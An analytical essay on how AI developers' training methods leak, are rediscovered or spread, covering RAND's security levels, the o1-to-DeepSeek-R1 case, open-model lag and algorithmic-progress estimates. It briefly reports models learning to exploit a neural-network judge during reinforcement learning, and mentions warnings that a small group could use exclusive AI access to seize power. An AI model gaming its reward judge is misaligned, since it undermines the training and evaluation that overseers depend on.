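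OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, fits this pattern fairly well. Rumours of the project, then called Q*, reached the press in November 2023, and OpenAI released the model in September 2024. So the company kept the details secret for about ten months after outsiders had heard about the project.

AI methods might leak faster than the technologies Mansfield studied, since software is easier to copy than a factory and AI researchers change jobs often. But Mansfield found that processes leaked somewhat more slowly than products, and a training method is a process that customers can't take apart. A reasonable first guess seems to be that a valuable method used by many employees will leak in about a year, though it could take much less time or much more.

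### RAND's five security levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied how companies could keep methods in for longer. At a workshop in May 2025, 20 experts rated how feasible each kind of attack would be for attackers with different resources. The resulting list has 44 kinds, from stolen passwords and tampered software to bribery, surveillance and break-ins. RAND took 38 of them from its earlier study of model weights. The six new ones include conversations with current employees and risks from former employees. They matter mainly because people can describe a method from memory, which they can't do with a file of model weights.

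The experts worried most about people, including those who accidentally reveal something at a conference or over a drink. They also thought even an amateur could carry out several kinds of attack, because these depend more on the defender's carelessness than on the attacker's skill.

Most of the panel were security specialists, and RAND lists only one expert in AI research and one in AI safety. The study is therefore probably more reliable on how attackers get in than on how much the defences would slow research.

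RAND defines five security levels, each aimed at a stronger attacker and each including the measures of the levels below:

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Examples of what the company adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Software that detects intrusions |
| 2 | One professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Encrypted devices, exit procedures, sharing only with teams that need to know |
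| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments, no personal devices, monitoring of staff behaviour |
| 4 | 100 specialists with a year, up to $10 million and a state's help | Isolated networks, shielded rooms, rules on travel and publication |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with several years, up to $1 billion and a state's help | Cleared staff, no remote work, living quarters on site |

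Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that many developers already meet the first two levels or should want to, and that an ordinary company could reach the third. They are more cautious about the fifth, saying only that a company at that level could "plausibly" claim to stop most top-priority operations by the strongest states.

### Why compartments matter so much

The central measure at every level above the first is compartmentalization, which means dividing methods into groups and letting each employee see only the groups their job requires. At level 2 this is an informal habit. Level 3 adds lists of authorized people and separate confidentiality agreements. At level 4 encryption separates the compartments, so even a system administrator in one can't read another's files. At level 5 nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

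A rough calculation shows why the number of people matters. The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept 80% of its recruits for at least two years, the best rate among the large AI developers it compared. That works out at about 10% leaving each year. Suppose that half of them join a competitor, or 5% of staff a year. If 50 people know a method, the chance that none of them joins a competitor within a year is 0.95^50, or about 8%. If only five people know it, the chance is 77%. (This treats each departure as independent, although colleagues sometimes leave together.)

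Compartments hinder research, which often depends on combining work from different areas. Moonshot's QK-Clip, for example, fixed a problem in attention that came from the optimizer. If attention and optimizers had been in separate compartments, the attention team would have seen a problem it couldn't explain, and the optimizer team wouldn't have known about it. RAND's team acknowledges that keeping people in a single compartment is particularly hard in AI research for this reason.

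### What levels 4 and 5 would cost

RAND gives no price for the upper levels, because most of the burden would come from changes to how people work. At level 4, researchers would handle sensitive methods on networks with no outside connection, in soundproofed rooms shielded against radio signals, and would be screened on the way out. They could work remotely only from approved, fixed locations. The company would review their publications, restrict their international travel and require them to report certain relationships. It would also make them take holidays and rotate duties, so that someone else could notice anything odd while they were away.

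Level 5 would end remote work on these methods and might require staff to live on site. Arranging secure buildings and cleared staff can take years, and the company would probably need the government's help. The rules would have no exceptions, even during an emergency that stopped the company's systems.

Such rules would drive some researchers away, possibly to the competitors the rules are meant to keep out. Hardly any of the experts disputed how serious the drawbacks were, but they disagreed about whether the benefits outweighed them. They also disagreed about measures such as shielded rooms, which most of those from intelligence considered essential and some from ordinary cybersecurity did not.

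Longer secrecy is closer to a one-time gain, while slower research sets a company back further every year. Suppose the security rules keep each method secret for an extra year but slow the company's research by a quarter. A rival doing its own research at full speed then catches up by three months every year, so the extra year is gone after four years. Strict security helps more against rivals that mostly copy.

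### When AI agents hold the methods

When AI agents do research, some of a company's formerly tacit knowledge is stored in files. An agent's logs can record every idea, setting and result, including failures that a human researcher would only half remember. Someone who copied the logs of Karpathy's experiment would get all 700 attempts and could give them to another agent as a starting point.

Agents can also leak methods without anyone attacking them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may show employees material from compartments they aren't supposed to see. If a company trains its next model on its own code, a customer who asks that model for a faster training program might also get an unpublished optimizer, much as people can already get Muon from models trained on public code. RAND's second level therefore controls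 the use of sensitive methods as training data, and its fourth bans coding assistants that run on outside servers. The ban would have little effect on a developer that runs its own model on its own machines, but it would greatly disrupt a company that relies on a competitor's model.

In other ways, agents may make secrets easier to keep. They don't change employers or socialize with people from other companies. If agents find a method, write the code and run the training, perhaps only a few people need to understand the method. The company can also delete an agent's working memory, which it can't do with an employee's. Methods would then be more like model weights, which employees can't carry out in their heads.

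How much staff know about the agents' methods depends on how closely they supervise the agents. Staff need to see the methods to check the work, so a company that hid them to protect secrecy would give up some control over its research. For now, people choose most of the research directions and review the results, so the methods are both recorded in logs and known to staff, and security has to cover both.

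### How much is there to protect?

This effort makes sense only if companies have secrets worth protecting. Buck Shlegeris and Anders doubt that companies have much "secret sauce". Their main evidence is that open-weight models aren't far behind closed ones, even though open-weight developers have less computation and worse data. Shlegeris guesses that a job inside a frontier company would currently be about as informative as seeing public and semi-public information 2.5 months early. The median answer from the company staff he asked was similar.

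But that guess concerns information that helps make AI go well, and a method can be useless for that and still be very valuable to a competitor. A safety researcher would learn almost nothing from an optimizer that cut training costs by 30%. Buck and Anders also point out in a footnote that open models probably owe a lot to distillation, so the gap in capability understates the gap in methods. They consider it unimportant that open developers keep their data mixes private, but if Epoch AI is right about data, those mixes are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

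Companies have had some real secrets. Besides the training behind o1, Buck and Anders mention the Chinchilla rule, which people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew before DeepMind published it. The frontier laboratory also had a private program for balancing experts across chips, though OpenEvolve later outperformed it.

It may be most likely that a company has few large secrets and many small ones, such as data filters, kernels, settings and employees' memories of what failed. No single leak would reveal them all, and a spy would struggle to know what to take. A competitor that hired five or six of the right people could get much of this knowledge, and in California it could do so legally.

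### Whether secrecy is desirable

People also disagree about whether better secrecy would be good. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that weak security at American laboratories was letting China get their most important methods. He argued that a developer only two months ahead has too little time to be careful, while one with a lead of a year or two could slow down when it ran into a safety problem.

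Secrecy may also slow misuse. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out methods for post-training and for getting more out of a finished model, because they are cheap to apply. A small group that couldn't train a large model could use them to make a publicly available one more dangerous. But they take no position on which methods to share, and call the general question "highly contested".

The main argument on the other side is about power. Buck and Anders expect a company that pulls ahead by using AI for its research to feel less pressure to release its models. Its internal models would then get further ahead of its public ones, and outsiders might no longer hear the gossip they rely on. The public could learn of important decisions only after they had become irreversible. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) goes further and warns that a small group with exclusive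 access to the strongest systems could use them to seize power. Hanson thought leaks would reduce this danger.

Strict security could also silence the people best placed to warn of a danger. A company can review what its staff publish and whom they meet to stop them from passing on an optimizer, but it can use the same rules to stop them from reporting a danger. RAND's security levels include whistleblower protection from level 2 upwards. At level 5, though, a potential whistleblower might see only one compartment of the work and not realise that anything was wrong.

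Both sides have a point, and which point matters more depends largely on who leads and how they behave. Secrecy would help an effort to halt all AI research by limiting how many developers have the latest methods, but it would also make it harder to check that those developers had stopped.

A company can keep its methods private and still let outsiders examine its models, since testers don't need to know which optimizer trained a model to find out whether it is dangerous. Buck and Anders cite a California law, SB 53, under which developers report to the state every three months on risks from models they use internally. These reports depend on what the company chooses to disclose. METR's partly redacted review of Anthropic gave outsiders a closer look.

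## How soon would others find a secret method for themselves?

Strict security can slow leaks, but it can't stop a competitor from having the same idea or hide a product the developer wants to sell. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 is the best-documented example. OpenAI never explained how it trained o1, but within months several competitors had models that worked in much the same way.

### From o1 to R1

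OpenAI disclosed the general approach when it launched o1. *Learning to reason with LLMs*, the launch announcement of 12 September 2024, described using large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought (its reasoning trace). A graph showed scores on AIME, a hard American school mathematics exam, rising steadily with more training and with more time to think. GPT-4o had solved 12% of the 2024 problems, and o1 solved 74%. OpenAI also published o1's reasoning on a few sample problems.

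OpenAI kept secret o1's training algorithm, the practice problems and how it scored the model's attempts. It showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly for "competitive advantage". Outsiders had to guess at the rest, and CSET reported that observers thought o1 had learned from examples of step-by-step reasoning produced by people.

When OpenAI's o1 came out, rumours about the project had been going round for ten months, yet no competitor had released anything like it. DeepSeek followed with its R1 model just over four months later. Moonshot released a reasoning model on the same day as R1, as Labenz points out in *Emergency Pod*.

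Competitors learned something from trying o1, but much of the change was probably in their motivation. Suppose an experiment costs $10 million and would be worth $50 million if it worked. A company that gives it a 10% chance expects to get back $5 million, so it spends the money on something else. Once a competitor is selling a model built that way, the company might put the chance at 80% and expect to get back $40 million.

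DeepSeek then published what OpenAI had withheld. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe training a first version, R1-Zero, with GRPO, an algorithm that DeepSeek had published months before o1 came out. It works like this:

1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question.
2. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward r, say 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. (A second reward, for using the required format, is left out here.)
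3. Each answer gets an "advantage", (r − mean)/standard deviation, calculated over the 16 rewards.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

If four of the 16 answers are right, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a right answer gets +1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, it gets +3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO needs less compute than PPO, the older standard algorithm, because it doesn't use a second model of about the same size to estimate how well an answer is going.

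R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This training included no worked examples, so human-written ones were evidently unnecessary, whether or not OpenAI had used them. Guo and colleagues also explain that they didn't use a neural network to score the reasoning problems because models learn to exploit such a judge in large-scale training. That explanation could have saved a competitor weeks of work.

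R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-thought. DeepSeek therefore started R1's training with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and added further rounds of training. According to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, R1 beat o1 on five of 11 benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests.

OpenAI's approach became public mostly through DeepSeek. Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed the R1 paper for *Nature*, told Science News that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand" (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*). Another researcher, Huan Sun, thought R1 might have inspired almost all the 2025 work on reinforcement learning in language models.

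### Did DeepSeek train on o1's answers?

DeepSeek benefited from knowing that o1 worked, but whether it also trained R1 on text from OpenAI's models is disputed. In January 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, claimed there was "substantial evidence" of distillation but gave no details (Fortune, 2025). Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI's Latest Rivals Are Getting Help From… OpenAI* that OpenAI researchers suspected several competitors of using o1 to generate training data. A year later, OpenAI told Congress in a memo that DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to get around OpenAI's defences (Taipei Times, 2026).

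Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 hadn't learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages used to train the base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but they say they didn't add any on purpose. Every developer that trains on recent web pages benefits from other developers' models in this way.

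Lewis Tunstall, another of the referees, couldn't be completely sure that DeepSeek was telling the truth, but he thought other laboratories' replications showed that the recipe probably didn't need OpenAI's examples. DeepSeek's own scores also suggest this. If it did use o1's answers, they were most likely among the readable examples at the start of R1's training. R1-Zero was trained without those examples, yet R1's AIME score of 79.8% was only about two points higher. This argument relies on DeepSeek's description of training data that it hasn't released. Still, DeepSeek probably could have built a strong reasoning model without o1's text, though perhaps not as soon if o1 hadn't come first.

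### How long a lead might last

A simple model helps to show what determines the length of a lead. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Suppose n rivals are each looking for a method that one company keeps secret, and each finds it at a constant rate of λ a year. The chance that a given rival still hasn't found it after t years is e^(−λt), so the chance that none of them has is e^(−nλt). Adding this up over all t gives the expected time until the first rival succeeds:

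expected lead = 1/(nλ).

With five rivals and λ = 0.4, the average lead would be 1/(5 × 0.4) = 0.5 years, or six months. A single rival would need two and a half years on average. With five rivals, there is a 50% chance that the lead would end within about four months and a 14% chance that it would last more than a year.

Now suppose AI makes research three times as fast. What happens to the lead depends on who has the AI:

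| Who speeds up | Expected lead | Leader's progress in that time, in months at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 months | 6 |
| Everyone, 3 times | 2 months | 6 |
| Leader 3 times, rivals 2 times | 3 months | 9 |
| Only the leader, 3 times | 6 months | 18 |

If all the companies speed up equally, the leader is fewer months ahead but still ahead by the same amount of progress. If only the leader speeds up, its lead in progress triples. So a short lead in months doesn't mean the companies are close in capability, and a government that needs six months to respond to a new method may be too late even if the leader's advantage hasn't grown.

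The model can also be used to estimate roughly how much security lengthens the lead. Suppose that leaks occur at an average rate of one a year, and that rivals find the method themselves at a combined rate of two a year. The expected lead is then 1/(2 + 1) years, or four months, and perfect security would add two months. If automated research triples the rivals' rates while the leak rate stays the same, perfect security would add only about nine days.

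All this applies only to the first rival to find the method. The last of the five would take 5.7 years on average to find it if it had to work alone. But if the first publishes, as DeepSeek did, the others get the method at the same time as everyone else.

### Why discoveries come in clusters

The model's least realistic assumption is probably that rivals search independently at a constant rate. Companies read the same papers and hire from the same small group of people, so they tend to have the same half-finished ideas. Their AI systems have also learned from much the same text. Two companies that ask similar models to speed up the same kind of program may well get similar suggestions, and they may even be renting the same model.

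In 2016 the computer scientist Henry Yuen proved that when players who share quantum entanglement must win many rounds of a game played at once, their chance of success falls at least at a certain slow rate. Whether it always falls exponentially remained open. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes trying GPT-5.5 on the question and making little progress. A month later OpenAI had a proof, which started from where Yuen's 2016 paper left off.

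The paper had been public for ten years, so the missing piece was probably a strong enough model or a better way of using one. Once one company has that, others with similar models may be close behind, so years can pass with no discovery and then several can come within weeks. A company's lead in a method of this kind will last about as long as its lead in models.

Similar models can also fail in similar ways. In Epoch AI's invention test, models from two companies both fell far short of a recent human method. A method that needs an unusual idea could stay secret for a long time, even if many rivals search for it with the same kind of AI.

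### Two refutations of the same hypothesis

The clearest recent example of clustering comes from theoretical computer science. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n variables can be set to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2^n attempts. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs exponential time, at least about 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero.

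On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Lance Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly 2 to the power of n log log n/√(log n), leaving out constants. As n grows, that exponent eventually falls below cn for any positive constant c. OpenAI supplied a computer-checked proof, and Anthropic released its own refutation soon afterwards.

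Anthropic's model had found the core of the algorithm on 16 October, before the announcement, so Anthropic didn't get the idea from it. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) gives the same date. If two unrelated discoveries could each have come at any time in those 27 years, the chance of their falling within ten days of each other would be about one in 500. That figure is only a rough guide, because OpenAI hasn't given a date for its discovery and people notice coincidences more than their absence. But a common cause is far more plausible than coincidence, and the obvious one is that both companies' models had recently become good enough.

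By 28 October, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof. They had a published refutation to work from, so this shows how quickly experts can absorb and improve a result, but it is little evidence of how quickly they would have found it on their own.

An earlier case is less clear. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hours earlier, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted about progress on it with Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Buckmaster also said he had been in contact with OpenAI, and his work with Alpöge built on an earlier programme by other mathematicians. The two announcements may have come so close together partly because each side knew about the other.

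These cases probably make rediscovery look easier than it would be for a secret training method. Everyone in the field knew what the Exponential Time Hypothesis said, whereas a rival may not know that a secret method exists or what problem it solves. Checking a finished proof by computer also takes little computation, but a company has to train a very large model to find out whether an optimizer still works at that scale.

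A company that finds a way to halve its training costs also has a strong incentive to keep it secret. The refutation, by contrast, could bring OpenAI prestige only if published, and it had no commercial value to protect. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm just tries every combination unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

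Keeping a method secret also keeps competitors from learning where to look. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood suggests that people had made limited progress on another conjecture because they believed it was true. Competitors who have wrongly concluded that a training method won't work can waste a lot of time in the same way.

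A training method is easier to match in one respect, though, because a rival can use a different method that works about as well. Moonshot and Zhipu used different methods to keep attention scores from growing too large, and both worked well enough to train a large model.

### How well agents fill in the missing steps

A rival often has part of the information, such as a rumour or a vague description, and has to work out the rest. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* gives an idea of how well AI can do this by testing agents on reproducing past speedrun records. The score is the share of the human speedup that the agent recovers. If people had cut the training time from ten minutes to eight and the agent cut it from ten to nine, the agent would score 50%.

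The researchers tested four models from early 2025 with five ways of organizing the search. Without hints, no combination recovered more than 20% on average. OpenAI's o3-mini generally did best with hints, and these were its scores:

| Hint | A similar situation for a rival | Average speedup recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Description in words | An engineer explains the change over a drink | 16–26% |
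| Short paper-like summary | The developer publishes a paper without code | 12–25% |
| Pseudocode (an outline of the program) | Someone leaks a design document | 40–43% |
| All three | Several of these leak together | 24–46% |

Descriptions in words barely helped, because the agents couldn't reliably turn them into working code. More information sometimes made the results worse. One improvement used a software tool that the models may not have known. When the researchers gave them its documentation, o3-mini's score on that task fell from 10% to 6%.

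The agents also had trouble building on their own work. When o3-mini had to start each task from its previous program instead of the human one, it recovered about 60% of the first speedup, 20% of the second, and nothing by the third. A rival that has to reconstruct a whole training recipe faces the same problem, because mistakes in one part make the next part harder.

Those models are now very old. In Prime Intellect's offline experiment of August 2026, Claude Fable 5 got about 80% of the way to the human record. That contest was narrower than the earlier benchmark, and the agent had days to work on it, while a run in the earlier benchmark took about ten hours. The model may also have learned some of the human tricks from its training data. Even so, the gap between 20% and 80% is too large for the easier conditions to explain entirely. For small improvements that an agent can test with little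 compute, the rediscovery rate λ has probably risen a great deal since early 2025. No comparable measurement exists for methods whose benefits show up only in a very large training run.

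## How fast do improvements reach the rest of the field, and how much stays private?

Companies don't announce when they start using a secret method, so outsiders can't time its spread directly and have to study released models instead. Studies that compare how well different developers' models score for the computation that went into them suggest that some developers have a large private advantage. Other studies measure how long it takes before anyone can download a model as good as the best commercial one, and they suggest that followers are only a few months behind.

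### Compute, shared progress and "secret sauce"

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and fitted this equation:

ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + β log₁₀(C) + period + developer + model

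Here y is the model's score, corrected for guessing, and C is the number of operations used to train it. The left side is the log-odds of a right answer, which can keep rising while the score levels off below 100%. The period term is the same for all models released around the same time, and the developer term is the same for all of one company's models. The model term is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

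The fitted value of β is 0.79, so ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score of 50% to 69%. Dividing another term by β converts it into powers of ten of compute. The period term is 0.69 higher for models from July 2024 to March 2025 than for models from the first year of data. The estimated effect of shared progress is therefore equivalent to having 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5, times as much compute.

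Among large developers, the same conversion puts Nvidia at 61 times the efficiency of a group of small developers, Microsoft at 60.5 times and DeepSeek at only 2.3 times. Within the same company, a model at the 90th percentile uses its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, even after allowing for compute and release date.

At the frontier, compute matters far more than shared progress or one company's advantage over another. Meta's Llama 2 70B was the best model in the first year of data, scoring 30%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was the best in the last period, scoring 85%. Compute accounts for 77% of the first model's performance and 88% of the second's. The log-odds rose by about 2.5 between the two. Extra compute alone would have added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and OpenAI's advantage over Meta 0.3, but GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards, which subtracted 1.3. Mertens and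 colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to compute.

OpenAI never published GPT-4.5's training compute. The dataset uses an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 operations, which looks high, since Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a later model from xAI, used an eighth as much. Even if GPT-4.5 used only a tenth of the estimated compute, extra compute would still have added 2.1, three times as much as shared progress. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the ranking seems to hold.

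### What a developer's advantage consists of

The developer term covers everything a company consistently does better than others, including its data, its engineering and its use of other models to train its own.

Nvidia's Minitron 4B is the smallest model from a major developer to score above 15% in the dataset. It used about 10^21.4 operations, a fiftieth of what an early Google model needed for a similar score. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a model with 15 billion weights and distilling the original into the smaller version. The operation count matches the retraining alone, on about 94 billion tokens, and training the larger model had taken roughly 300 times as many operations. Microsoft trained its best-known models of the period, the Phi series, partly on text written by larger models.

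Much of the 61-fold advantage therefore probably comes from compute spent on a different model. The methods also aren't very secret, since both companies published papers on them.

The estimates for the companies with the most to keep private are too imprecise to be much use. OpenAI's multiplier is estimated at about 10, but given the published standard error, it could be anywhere from 0.2 to more than 500. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are just as uncertain.

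A company can also keep a lasting advantage even if each of its methods spreads quickly. Suppose the whole field becomes 2.8 times as efficient each year and one company always gets each improvement six months before everyone else. Its models would stay about 1.7 times (√2.8) as efficient as everyone else's. A 61-fold advantage would require a four-year head start (2.8^4 ≈ 61), but the data cover only two and a half years, so a head start can't explain it.

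The estimate of shared progress is also uncertain. Almost all of the gain appears between the first period and the second, when the period term reaches 0.70, and the term rises no further in the third. When Mertens and colleagues use only the 122 models from major developers, the gain shrinks to about 2.2-fold and could be due to chance.

They infer that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume, because part of the efficiency gain is proprietary. This may be true, but the regression can't test it, because it gives each developer one fixed advantage for the whole period and has no term for a method that starts at one company and reaches the others a year later. The analysis also leaves out reasoning models, so it misses the spread of o1's approach to DeepSeek and Moonshot.

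### How far behind are open models?

The lag of open-weight models is easier to measure, because anyone can test them and their release dates are public. Epoch AI has measured it, and so have two government bodies, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figures.

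| Date of estimate | Source | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Broad index, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro on CAISI's own set of tests | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Broad index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
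| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Zhipu's GLM-5.3 on cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| 3 December 2026 | Raschka | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on a broad index | 93 days |

Some of the differences come from the method. For its May estimate, Epoch AI identified the best open model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, then found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from resampled data and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. Under a stricter rule that required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag would be six months instead of four.

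Raschka measures the lag by finding the first commercial model that matched an open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before the comparison. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day after that because no better open model appeared. The lag therefore depends on whether one measures it just after a release or just before the next. It also depends on the developer. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

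The choice of test probably matters more. Developers can train on tasks similar to those in a public benchmark, sometimes without meaning to, and Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse when the questions are private. Across 17 benchmarks in the first half of 2026, open models were roughly eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six on public ones. Private tests may exaggerate the lag a little, because testers often run open models through hosting companies that don't always set them up properly. The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of following IKEA furniture assembly from photographs.

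The gap shows no clear trend. It has narrowed in cybersecurity, where AISI had measured six to ten months for open models released in 2025, while Epoch AI's broad average has grown slightly. Four to eight months is a reasonable summary for 2026, and the shorter end is more believable for skills that are easy to test.

### Why a lag in models isn't a lag in methods

When one company is behind another, outsiders can't tell from the gap alone whether it has too few chips or has plenty but uses old methods. A company with fewer chips can need months to match a competitor's model even if it knows exactly how the competitor trained it.

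Suppose the leader's physical compute grows fivefold a year and its efficiency 2.8-fold, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. A follower with the same methods but a tenth of the compute will reach the leader's current level in log(10)/log(14) = 0.87 years, or ten and a half months. A follower with the same compute but year-old methods has 2.8 times less effective compute and will get there sooner, in log(2.8)/log(14) = 0.39 years, or under five months.

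Real followers are closer than this calculation suggests, even though they often have much less compute. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) scored 148 on the broad index and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 150, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 operations and, much more speculatively, that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25. If these estimates are right, Moonshot roughly matched GPT-5 within six months using about an eleventh of the compute.

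At 2.8-fold a year, six months of progress would cut the compute needed by a factor of only 1.7. The rest of the difference must have another explanation. Moonshot may have had better methods than OpenAI used for GPT-5, trained on stronger models' answers, or tuned its model to the benchmarks. The estimate for GPT-5 could also be far too high. We can't tell from the lag which explanation is right, but it gives no reason to think that Moonshot's methods were six months old.

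Unreleased models add another distortion. By Raschka's count, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind o1. But the rumours about o1 had begun fourteen months before R1 came out, so OpenAI's real head start on the idea was much longer. Companies also hold back strong models for safety or commercial reasons, and those never appear in the comparison. (Open-weight developers have unreleased models too, so the bias isn't all in one direction.)

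If the leading companies stopped releasing models but continued their research, the measured lag would fall to zero as soon as someone matched their last public model, even if their actual lead was growing.

### Three times a year or sixty?

A figure of 2.8-fold a year is in the middle of a wide range of estimates. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a range of 16- to 60-fold. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to advanced AI development. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks even 3-fold is misleadingly high. They disagree less than it appears, because they are measuring different things.

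MIRI estimated how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls. For each level on a capability index, the analysis selected each model that reached that level with less compute than any before it, then fitted a line to estimate how fast this minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall across levels was 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to levels with better data was 57-fold a year, rounded up in the analysis's title.

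Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model outperformed the older one with a tenth of the training compute, which is a rate of improvement in training efficiency of about 40-fold a year. But it reasons at length before it answers, and uses so many more tokens that it costs more to run. Higher running costs for users therefore offset part of the saving in training.

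The results are very noisy, with individual levels giving rates from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind said such a range was a sign of an unreliable method, and first suspected that two unusually wasteful models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were responsible. Shah withdrew that point after a rerun without them left the median at 16 and lowered the average only to 44. Shah still thought the estimate was too high, because newer models are better tuned to benchmarks and do more reasoning, but agreed that threefold was too low an estimate for catching up.

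MIRI and Shah ended up with similar predictions for one level of capability. MIRI predicted that the training compute needed would fall 20-fold within a year, and Shah predicted about 13-fold. MIRI was very uncertain about the general rate, giving an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 200.

This rate includes the gains from distillation, synthetic data and every other advantage of following other developers. It is the right rate for estimating how soon a small developer could match today's best model, but it is little help in estimating how fast the best models improve.

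Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, estimates that the core learning method has improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. The estimate excludes data, code written for particular chips, the transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction. Tuning code for a given chip can bring a large gain at first, but the gain is limited because no program can use more than 100% of the chip. A new generation of chips then requires new tuning.

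Byrnes also disputes a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Over seven years that would compound to about 16,000-fold, which Byrnes finds unbelievable. Double counting may explain the high figure. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, buys more chips, drops to 40% because the chips have to wait for each other, and then rewrites its code to get back to 60%. It might record a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, even though it has only returned to its earlier level of use and has already counted the new chips as extra compute.

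That could well be part of the answer. But Amodei was guessing at the current rate, which may not have held for all seven years. And he knows about methods Anthropic hasn't published, while Byrnes says he has never trained a language model. Large private gains would also explain the difference, and outsiders can't rule them out.

As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, Karpathy's small training program, which can train a model to match OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 for $73. The original cost about $43,000 to train. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving might come from cheaper hardware (6-fold), better data (8-fold), better learning methods (5-fold) and code tuned to the chips (2.5-fold). The individual factors are guesses, but the total is fairly solid. Excluding cheaper hardware, the saving is 100-fold over seven years, or 1.9-fold a year.

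Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of using a model to reach a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. For open models, whose prices competition keeps close to cost, the fall was about threefold a year after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The similarity to Epoch AI's figure for training seems to be a coincidence. Byrnes attributes most of the fall to distillation, which keeps improving small models as the large ones get better.

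| What gets cheaper | Improvement per year | What the estimate includes |
|---|---|---|
| Training, through better core methods only | 1.3-fold (Byrnes) | Architecture and optimizer, without the transformer or Chinchilla |
| Pretraining a model to a fixed level | 2.8-fold (Epoch AI) | Also data, the transformer and its growing advantage at larger scale |
| Running a model of a given ability | About 3-fold (Gundlach and colleagues) | Smaller and distilled models, without cheaper hardware |
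| Matching an existing model by any means | 16- to 60-fold (MIRI) | Also post-training, distillation and longer reasoning |

### Why the same method helps a large developer more

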